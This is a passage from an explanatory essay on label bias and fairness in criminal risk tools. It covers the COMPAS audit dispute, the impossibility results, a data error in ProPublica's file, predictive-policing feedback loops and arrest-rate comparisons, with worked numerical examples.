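Several statisticians agreed with Northpointe on the choice of measure. Their objection, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise it, is that false positive rates depend on how common rearrest is in each group, so a gap between the groups' rates is weak evidence of a fault in the tool. The statisticians argued that more Black defendants in Broward had high scores partly because more of them had prior arrests, which help to predict new ones. This is a fair point about the tool, but it leaves open whether prior arrests measured behaviour equally well in both groups.

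### Why no tool could pass both tests

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two readings are tied together by a formula. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate. Then

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is true by definition for any tool and any data, as the Broward counts illustrate. Among Black defendants, 1,901 had a new arrest and 1,795 did not, a ratio of 1.06 to 1. COMPAS correctly flagged 1,369 of the 1,901, or 72%. It wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795, which is 0.59 wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying 1.06 × 0.72 × 0.59 gives 0.45 wrong flags per person without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate.

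| | *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) | Wrong flags per correct flag | Share of rearrested people flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Suppose Northpointe had met its own standard exactly, with equal predictive value in the two groups, and had also equalised the false negative rates. The second and third factors would then be the same for both groups. The first would still be 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so the false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. For example, with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

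Meeting ProPublica's standard of equal error rates would make the same flag indicate a different risk for each group. If both groups had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35%, 70% of flagged Black defendants would be arrested again, compared with 58% of flagged white defendants. When base rates differ, a tool can have equal predictive values and equal error rates of both kinds only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

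Base rates do not explain the whole gap in the file. On their own, they would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the white rate, but the actual ratio was 1.91. Among defendants who had a new arrest, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its predictive value was also slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85. A single cut-off tends to produce this pattern when one group has higher scores on average.

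Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a parallel result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Theirs concerns scores that express a probability between 0 and 1, so it does not depend on where anyone puts a cut-off. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, restate it in terms of averages. Let *y* be a group's average score among people who go on to have the outcome, and *x* the average among people who do not. Calibration requires at least that the group's overall average score equal its base rate, so that *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranged, this becomes

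*x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

Two further criteria require both groups to have the same *x*, the average score among people without a new arrest, and the same *y*, the average score among people with one. These criteria correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. If the base rates differ, calibrated scores can meet both criteria only when prediction is perfect, with *x* at 0 and *y* at 1. For example, if people with a new arrest averaged a score of 0.60 in both Broward groups, calibrated scores would have to average 0.42 among Black defendants without a new arrest and 0.26 among white defendants without one.

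Neither proof is specific to software, so a judge who estimated each defendant's chance of rearrest by hand would face the same conflict. Zehlike and colleagues accept that someone has to choose among the three criteria, and they offer a method for reaching a compromise. The decision-maker gives each criterion a weight, and an algorithm shifts the scores towards the corresponding compromise, though it cannot fully satisfy all three.

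Both results concern whichever label the analyst uses, which here is rearrest. If police recorded offences by Black residents more completely than those by white residents, the true base rates of offending could be closer than 51% and 39%, or even equal, and the conflict would be correspondingly smaller for a tool that predicted offending. The Broward file cannot show whether this is the case, for the reason illustrated by the invented town with two possible histories.

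### An error that anyone could have found

ProPublica's two-year file was built wrongly, but researchers tested fairness methods on it for three years without noticing. Barenstein found the fault by plotting how many people were assessed with COMPAS each week.

ProPublica's arrest data ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The two-year file should have stopped at that date, but it ran to the end of December 2014, and everyone in it assessed after the cut-off had a new arrest. This happened because the reporters kept anyone who had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. A person assessed in December 2014 and arrested again the following summer stayed in the file, while a person assessed the same month with no new arrest was dropped for having only about 15 months of follow-up.

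In this way the file gained 998 people it should not have had, all of them recidivists. The share of people with a new arrest, by quarter of assessment, is between 35% and 38% up to the end of March 2014. It then jumps to 99% and stays at 100% for the rest of the year. Removing the 998 lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. (Barenstein also tried an earlier cut-off, in mid-January 2014, to allow for time that people spent in custody, and got 36.3%.)

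| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people who had a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low-scored people who had no new arrest | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
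| Accuracy | 64% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds when the error is corrected. The false positive rate does not change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the error did not affect them. The false negative rate changes very little, because 62% of the extra recidivists had a score of 5 or more, compared with 63% of the recidivists who belonged in the file.

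Northpointe's figures change more, since predictive values depend directly on the base rate. In the corrected file, about half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest. The gap in predictive value between the groups widens from 4 points to 6, and the gap in accuracy from 3 points to more than 6, so the company's claim of near-equality looks somewhat weaker than it did in 2016. The two tests still conflict, because with the corrected base rates, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate 1.73 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

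In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica stated that one of its analyses included only people with two years of recidivism data. The two-year file does not fit that description. Northpointe also missed the error, as did three outside critics who published a rejoinder in the company's defence.

The fault came from a rule for choosing rows, not from structural bias in the sense used so far, since police recorded these arrests as they recorded any others. A table of assessment date against label would have shown the fault immediately, without any outside information. Checks of this sort are the part of a dataset audit that can succeed completely, and they take little work.

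Barenstein lists smaller problems that he did not try to correct. The data has unexplained dips in June and July 2013. The age column gives ages as of April 2016, when ProPublica collected the data, rather than at the time of assessment. Someone who left Florida and committed a crime elsewhere may appear to have no new arrest. Some people have long criminal records and low scores, which may reflect wrong matches or something unexpected in the formula.

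### The file as a benchmark

The file's flaws matter more because researchers have used it for more than auditing COMPAS. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fair machine learning from 2014 to mid-2021. The Broward file appeared in 81 of them, more than any other dataset except Adult, which appeared in 118. In most such work, researchers use the file as a benchmark, a common test for showing that a new method does better than older ones.

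The main critique of this practice is *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), in which Bao, Zhou and colleagues examine datasets from pretrial risk tools in general. They find measurement problems in every type of column that a fairness experiment needs. The outcome is a rearrest or a missed court date, and label bias can affect both. For race, officials often record what they observe rather than what the defendant reports, and the racial categories are unstable. Criminal history consists of past arrests and convictions, which can also reflect racial bias and which analysts can encode in several ways.

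Any bias in the arrest records carries over to the test labels, which are used to calculate both false positive rates and accuracy. A new method may therefore seem to narrow the gap in false positive rates with little loss of accuracy when it has not. Bao and colleagues add that results on such data support only limited claims about what would happen in a real court. Officials can decide how to use a score, and tools are deployed differently for different people, so equal error rates in the data may not lead to equal treatment.

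Fabris and colleagues point to more practical difficulties. The file does not clearly record who stayed in jail before trial, and detained people have less opportunity to be rearrested. According to Northpointe, it lacks several risk factors that COMPAS uses. It treats Hispanic as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. Researchers have no agreed way to clean it beyond ProPublica's procedure, which does not remove the 998 extra recidivists. Two papers that report results on "COMPAS" may therefore have used data on different people. The file also lists defendants' names next to their criminal histories, so identifying them is trivial.

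Bao and colleagues advise against using the Broward County file to demonstrate new methods and recommend well-designed simulations instead. They worry partly about the experiments and partly about the public debate, since people can cite a misleading result about "recidivism" in arguments over real courts. Their objection seems right for any paper that draws conclusions about justice from the file. It is weaker for a paper that uses the file only to check whether an algorithm runs as intended, although almost any table with two groups and unequal base rates would do for that.

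### Estimating the effect of race on scores

Error rates show that COMPAS had different results for two groups, but not whether race itself affects a person's score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to estimate that effect from ProPublica's data using causal inference methods, which aim to compare Black defendants with other defendants who are alike in every other respect. Each of the three COMPAS scales accounts for a third of the 60,789 rows in their table, so the table covers about 20,000 assessments, each entered three times.

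Their first method is weighting. Suppose 60 of 100 younger defendants are Black, and 40 of 100 older ones. Comparing average scores by race would then partly compare young people with old. Weighting counts each person by the inverse of the probability of their race given their age. A younger Black defendant counts 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times and an older one 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times, so the weighted total is 100 younger and 100 older Black defendants. Weighting the other defendants in the same way gives them the same mix of ages, so age can no longer explain a difference between the averages.

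Matching reaches the same goal by dropping defendants who have no close counterpart. The researchers paired Black with non-Black defendants who had similar recorded features, using three definitions of similarity, and compared scores within the pairs. The third method, a causal forest, grows many decision trees, each of which splits the defendants into small groups with similar features. It compares scores by race within these groups and averages the results over the trees.

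The estimate was 0.19 with weighting, between 0.12 and 0.18 with matching, and 0.12 with the causal forest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take these to mean that the average Black defendant gets a score 12% to 19% higher than other people, all else equal. For Hispanic defendants they give a range of 5% to 9%, although one of their matching estimates is 20%. They also find that married people get scores 31% to 33% lower than similar unmarried people.

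It is unclear what these are percentages of. The outcome in their table is the score from 1 to 10, which averages 3.58. If the estimates of 0.12 to 0.19 are points on that scale, they equal only about 3% to 5% of the average score. If the researchers first converted the scores to "high" and "low", as they do elsewhere in the article, the estimates would be differences of 12 to 19 percentage points in the chance of a high score, a much larger effect.

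The bigger difficulty is with the phrase "all else equal". Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for characteristics such as criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Their list of variables includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and the assessing agency. It doesn't include the number of prior arrests or convictions, the charge, education, employment or address. It does include a recommended supervision level, which presumably follows from the COMPAS scores. Controlling for it would then hide part of any difference in scores, which could make the estimates too low, while the missing criminal records could make them too high.

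The missing variables matter especially here because COMPAS calculates its scores by formula, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves state that the model does not consider race. Two people with identical inputs therefore get identical scores, whatever their race. If an analyst could hold all the inputs fixed, the estimated effect of race would be zero, so any effect that remains after adjusting for a few inputs must come from the others. Suppose Black defendants of a given age, sex and marital status have on average one more prior arrest than other defendants, and each prior arrest adds 0.15 points to the score. All three methods would then report an effect of about 0.15, but their agreement would not be further evidence of an effect of race, because all three would lack the data on prior arrests.

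The estimate still measures how much higher Black defendants' scores are than those of other defendants who are similar on a few recorded features. The difference may well come from biased policing, through its effect on arrest records. But it may also come from differences in behaviour, and the estimate cannot show how much comes from each.

### Whether models amplify the bias

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. They trained a logistic regression on these data, and its predictions put Black defendants in the high-risk group 2.66 times as often as others. They infer that COMPAS probably amplifies the bias in its own training data at least as much.

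The experiment does not support that step. The "high" and "low" labels in the data are COMPAS's output, so the regression was trained to predict COMPAS's labels from a few features. The increase from 2.07 to 2.66 is the difference between COMPAS and the regression's approximation of it. It does not show how COMPAS's output differs from the data Northpointe trained it on, which are not public.

Part of the increase may also come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose there are two types of defendant, and 60% of the first type have high scores but only 20% of the second do. A model that learns these rates perfectly and uses a cut-off of 50% will flag everyone of the first type and no one of the second. If half of group A and a quarter of group B belong to the first type, the true shares with high scores are 40% and 30%, but the predicted shares are 50% and 25%. The ratio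 between the groups rises from 1.33 to 2, although every probability was correct. The cut-off causes this increase, which harms people if courts act on the categories. A court that used the probabilities themselves would avoid it.

Another argument in the article is stronger. When the researchers forced a model to flag Black and other defendants at equal rates, its accuracy for Black defendants fell from 76% to 53%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute critics' claim that such a fall makes the public less safe. They argue that the labels are skewed, so a model that departs from them may reflect actual offending more accurately. They concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little. Their conclusion that fairness does not reduce safety therefore holds only if the correction is no larger than the racial bias in arrests, and nobody can determine that from the Broward data.

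### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When variables are missing, researchers can calculate the range of effects consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) did this with ProPublica's data in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. They reduced each variable to two values: Black or not, over 30 or not, male or female, felony or misdemeanour, more than two prior offences or not, and a COMPAS score above 5 or not.

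Their method needs a causal diagram, which shows which variables can influence which others. An algorithm proposes candidate diagrams from the patterns of correlation in the data, and the researchers rule out those that make no sense, such as one in which the charge influences the defendant's age. The method then repeatedly draws hidden causes and rules that are consistent with both the diagram and the data, and calculates the effect of race for each draw. The bounds are the middle 95% of the effects from 4,000 draws.

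Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely to have a score above 5. Rho and colleagues divide this raw gap into three parts. A direct effect would run straight from race to the score. An indirect effect would run through something that race influences, such as the number of prior offences. A "spurious" effect comes from hidden factors connected with both race and the score; their example is a defendant's postcode. The direct and indirect effects were zero, and the spurious effect was between 23 and 28 points.

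Neither this result nor Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's apparently contradictory claim that race causes higher scores rests on much evidence about causes. The zeros in the 2025 study come from its diagram, which contains no direct path from race to the score and none through prior offences. With those two parts assumed to be zero, the spurious part must equal the whole gap, so the narrow bounds don't show that the finding is precise. The diagram is also debatable. Rho and colleagues explain their method with an example in which racial bias makes judges stricter and so adds to a defendant's prior record, but the Broward diagram leaves out this kind of path. They warn that a different algorithm or different definitions of the variables could produce a different diagram.

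The bounds were wide where the diagram left more possibilities open. The indirect effect of being male could be anything from 6 points lower to 17 points higher, so even its direction was uncertain. Wide bounds like these probably give a fairer picture of what half a dozen recorded variables can establish about causes.

Rho and colleagues do not regard a spurious effect as harmless, either. They argue that if actual reoffending varied with postcode, its connection with race might be a coincidence of geography, but that a score is different because someone designed it. A formula that can infer where people live can put Black defendants at a disadvantage without using race. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the postcode helps to predict offending or only arrests, and therefore on what the label measures.

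### COMPAS today

Courts still use COMPAS, and its exact model remains a trade secret. In 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai described the tool as widely used and put its accuracy at no more than about 65%. They cite a 2018 experiment, published in *Science Advances*, in which people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted rearrest about as well. In its official response to the experiment, equivant objected to the mistake about the 137 inputs and complained that the experiment had no independent sample for validation.

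The public debate about COMPAS still relies largely on scores from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. Those scores cannot show how the tool performs elsewhere or whether equivant has since changed the formula. Repeating ProPublica's audit on current scores would not require equivant's cooperation, because ProPublica's reporters got their scores from a sheriff's office. It would require at least two years of follow-up after the last assessment.

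## Arrest records checked against surveys and victims' reports

Measuring label bias in police records requires a second source of data on the same behaviour, and the available source depends on the offence. Drug possession has no victim to report it, but people describe their own drug use in health surveys. Victims of robbery or assault usually see the offender and can describe them to police or survey interviewers. Comparisons with these sources suggest that arrests overstate Black people's share of drug offending but often understate their share of violent offending.

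### Drug records and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not depend on the police. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. For example, if the survey had shown that 15% of people of a certain age, sex and race used drugs, 200 such residents in one square of the city map would have added 30 users to that square's total.

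Drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white, at about 200 times the level elsewhere, while the estimated drug users lived all over the city, roughly in line with population density. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) compares two areas using the same data. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use in those areas was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

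Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest vendors of crime-prediction software. It forecasts crime for small areas from the type, place and time of past crimes. The formula comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes another nearby more likely for a while:

predicted rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of *θω* × e^(−*ω* × days since the crime)

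Here *θ* is the expected number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and *ω* controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, *ω* is 0.1 and an area's background rate is 0.20 crimes a day. A crime yesterday adds 0.045 and a crime ten days ago adds 0.018, so the forecast for today is 0.26. The algorithm uses only recorded crimes, so an area where police record more crimes gets a higher forecast.

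Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black people would have experienced these patrols at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Low-income households would also have experienced a disproportionate share of the patrols.

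The estimate of drug use also has weaknesses. The survey is national, so it may miss local patterns, and some respondents hide their drug use. Lum and Isaac reply that people have far more reason to hide it from the police than from a health survey. The estimate also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live. Lum defends this assumption in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. A count of resident users is a poor guide to the other third of incidents, which include sales. Still, such errors would have to be enormous to turn a ratio of 1.6 into one of 87.

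Another objection is that the experiment did not test PredPol as police used it. The Markup (2021) noted that it used none of the company's actual predictions. PredPol did not forecast drug crime, citing the likely bias. Mic's article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Lum answers that the study's argument applies to any model trained on uncorrected police records, and that other reasonable models would have produced similar forecasts. This is fair, but the study still measures bias in drug records, and the bias in a burglary forecast could be much smaller.

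### How a feedback loop works

Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation, in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The simulation added the extra crimes to the records each day, and the forecasts for the flagged squares rose further and further above the rest. This result assumes that extra patrols find extra crime, but it does not depend on the estimate of drug use.

Ensign and colleagues explain the mechanism with an urn of balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of them. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the corresponding neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball for that neighbourhood. Ideally, each neighbourhood's share of patrols would equal its share of crime.

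Suppose crime is equally common in neighbourhoods A and B, and a patrol in either finds a crime 10% of the time. Police have patrolled A more heavily in the past, so the urn starts with 90 balls for A and 10 for B. The chance of adding a ball for A is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This nine-to-one ratio matches the starting balls, so the urn does not tend towards an even split, even though the neighbourhoods have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. In this example, A's share will almost certainly stay within ten percentage points of 90%.

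If the crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each. B should get 52.4% of patrols, and at first 52.4% of new balls are for B. But once B's share of the urn reaches 52.4%, its share of new balls rises to 54.8%, because the officer now visits B more often and is also more likely to find crime on each visit there than in A. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the balls already in the urn. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

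The loop can be very slow when the two rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11%, the number of balls for A would typically have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B's share reached 90%. The loop works much faster when the rates differ more and old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Oakland's two busiest areas, removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, although a split based on estimated drug use would have sent 57% there.

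Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer is. Suppose reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight and both match the true crime rates. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, slightly more than the correct 52.4%. If the rates are 10% and 20%, B gets 73% when it should get 67%. B still gets too many patrols, but the officer no longer abandons A.

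Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction in which the system keeps each crime officers discover with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of patrols, the system keeps a tenth of the discoveries in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which offsets the uneven patrols. In their simulations, this brought the urn back to the correct shares. But the correction accounts only for where officers go. If officers overlook more offences in one neighbourhood, or its residents report fewer, the system's estimated crime rates will still be wrong.

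### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a field trial to test PredPol's effect on arrests. Brantingham and Mohler are two of PredPol's founders. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The algorithm drew the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew them on the others. Officers did not know which kind of map they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims mostly report themselves.

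The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but more crimes also occurred in the algorithm's boxes, so arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell. The rate in the algorithm's boxes was 5.6%, against 7.0% in the analysts', in North Hollywood, 10.7% against 10.3% in Southwest, and 8.5% against 14.9% in Foothill, where the fall was statistically significant.

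The trial could detect whether the algorithm changed who got arrested compared with an analyst, but not a bias that both shared. If the algorithm and the analysts both sent officers too often to Latino neighbourhoods, the ethnic shares of arrests would match and the test would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether arrests are biased in general, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The design also hides feedback, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so any crimes that officers discovered on one kind of day entered the records behind both kinds of map.

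The Los Angeles and Oakland results are therefore compatible, since the first concerns property crimes that victims report and the second concerns drug crimes that police discover. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a later trial in Pittsburgh whose designers left out drug offences and arrests for this reason and used selected crime reports and emergency calls.

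Crime reports are also biased, because victims in some places call the police less often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of Bogotá in which researchers generated crimes for each district and then deleted some according to how often victims there report them. Forecasts trained on the remaining crimes placed fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever their actual crime rate. This bias leads to too few patrols for people who may need them.

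### Newer evidence and current use

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's published method with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever recent crimes are densest. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes on average. The simulation added the detected crimes to the records each day. In half of the eight settings, it also added a random 40% of all crimes to represent victims' reports.

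Feedback affected both methods. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest difference in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. But the trends were mixed. In five settings, the difference in police share changed fastest under a hot-spot map based on the past month's crimes. In some settings the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

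The direction of that result is weak evidence about bias in Baltimore's records, because the simulation treats the recorded crimes as the true ones and gives every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate. A neighbourhood whose residents distrust the police and rarely call them would look safe. The simulation therefore measures what an allocation method adds to the records and leaves out the structural bias already in them. It does support a point that Lum and Isaac conceded in 2016, that human analysts working from the same data had often produced unequal policing too.

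Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues write that the city now uses more AI in law enforcement than before. Some of the best-known programmes elsewhere have ended. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Chicago had already dropped its "heat list", which named people instead of places. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, because an analysis of locations and arrests had put him among about 400 people likely to be involved in violence. Label bias in such a list affects named individuals. The European Union now bans predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits.

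### Arrest rates for violent crime

Many researchers treat arrests for violent crime as the least biased label available, because police have less choice about whether to act. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with the National Incident-Based Reporting System, to which US police agencies send details of the crimes they know about. A record can include the offender's race, usually from the victim's description, even if police never arrest anyone. Dividing arrests by incidents for each race gives that group's arrest rate.

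The researchers used records from 16 states between 2007 and 2016 and kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
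| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for all five offences. The gaps are small for murder and rape and large for robbery and assault. An arrest label taken at face value would therefore understate robbery and assault by Black offenders relative to white offenders, the reverse of the bias in drug arrests.

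Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. If each city had 1,000 assaults and applied its overall arrest rate equally to both groups, police would arrest 37% of Black offenders and 48% of white offenders across the two cities.

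Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, who make up most of the victims of Black offenders. Residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record crimes differently, and the data cannot separate these causes. A regression that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime left only a small racial difference for assaults, and its size and direction changed with the sample. When the victims were Black, for example, the higher arrest rate for white offenders shrank or reversed.

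Differences in arrest rates between places and offences may affect a risk tool as much as differences between races. Suppose 40% of released defendants in both Memphis and Nashville commit one simple assault. Police would rearrest about 10% of all released defendants in Memphis and 22% in Nashville, so a tool trained on both cities would rate people with the features common in Memphis as safer. A tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime will also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

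The incident reports also measure offending imperfectly. Victims can be mistaken, some arrests are wrongful, and agencies may leave out incidents they consider unfounded. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. Requiring the offender's race to be recorded also tends to remove unsolved cases. When every incident in the 16 states is included, the arrest rate for murder falls to 58%, presumably in part because police often learn the offender's race only when they find a suspect. The records also lack offender identifiers, so researchers cannot use them to track one person's reoffending.

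### Crimes the police never hear about

These arrest rates all leave out crimes that nobody reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) accounts for them using the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a representative sample of US households about crimes against them and whether the police found out. The paper uses 11,145 incidents with a single offender to estimate the chance that police learn of a crime, given features such as the weapon, any injury, and the age, sex and race of the victim and offender.

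They then weighted each police record by the inverse of that chance. If police learn of half of all robberies of a certain type, each recorded one counts as two. If police made 30 arrests for 100 recorded robberies of that type, the arrest rate is 30% for recorded robberies but 15% for all of them. Overall, police learned of about half of violent offences and made an arrest for about one in five.

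Police learned of crimes by Black offenders slightly more often, which partly offsets the lower arrest rate for the crimes they knew about. Suppose victims report 60% of robberies by Black offenders and 50% of those by white offenders, and police make arrests for 20% and 30% of the reported ones. The arrest rates for all robberies are then 12% and 15%, so the gap is 3 points instead of the 10 points among reported robberies. In the real data, counting all robberies also narrowed the gap, and the gaps for assaults were close to zero after accounting for the features of the crimes.

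The method works only if crimes with the same recorded features are equally likely to come to police attention in the survey and in the places the police data cover. Researchers cannot check this by linking records, because the two sources share no identifiers. Reporting also depends on factors missing from the model. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. It also cites research linking poor neighbourhoods with less willingness to report, though a later analysis found this only among men. A national survey has too few respondents in any one neighbourhood to measure such differences directly.

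Another approach is to look for odd patterns within the police records. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, divided Mexico City into 1,058 hexagons and used more than 1.8 million crime records to build a profile of each, including the hours and days of its recorded crimes. For each hexagon, their program finds the others with the most similar learned profiles and measures how far the hexagon departs from these peers. A large departure may mean that residents report crime less often, but a nightlife district or an administrative boundary may also cause it. The researchers therefore present the scores as a way to choose areas for further investigation, and say that finding the cause would take independent evidence such as a victim survey. The method could also miss under-reporting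 that many areas share, since those areas would become one another's peers and look normal.

### How much label bias would overturn a finding

When no second source is suitable, an analyst can still ask how large the label bias would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) call this a sensitivity analysis in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They consider "hidden recidivists", people who offended again without a new arrest. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the labels for Black defendants are correct. Their α, unrelated to Yeom and Tschantz's, is the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists.

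In the original Broward County file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. If α is 0.12, about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended without a new arrest, and the two groups have the same true rate of reoffending. COMPAS's error rates for white defendants then depend on how it scored those 294 people.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flagged people who reoffended |
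|---|---|---|---|
| White, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, all hidden recidivists had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, hidden recidivists scored like recorded ones | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, all hidden recidivists had high scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black | 45% | 28% | 63% |

The racial gap in false positive rates remains even when the true base rates are equal. White defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants in every row. If the hidden recidivists had scores like those of the recorded ones, the gap in false positive rates would widen from 22 points to 29. With equal base rates, a tool could satisfy both sides of the Broward dispute, but COMPAS still does not.

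Calibration is even more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test, which found no significant difference in rearrest rates between the races at the same score. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS would fail the test if 20 of the white defendants, fewer than 1%, were hidden recidivists. That is a worst case, with all 20 at a score of 8, where the groups already differed most. When the researchers limited hidden recidivists to a tenth of the true recidivists at any score, it took 30 for COMPAS to fail.

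Findings of unfairness can be just as sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. The researchers also built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That finding would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders, equal to 6.9% of all white recidivists, had reoffended without being arrested. Correcting the tool to match the arrest data could therefore introduce a bias where none existed.

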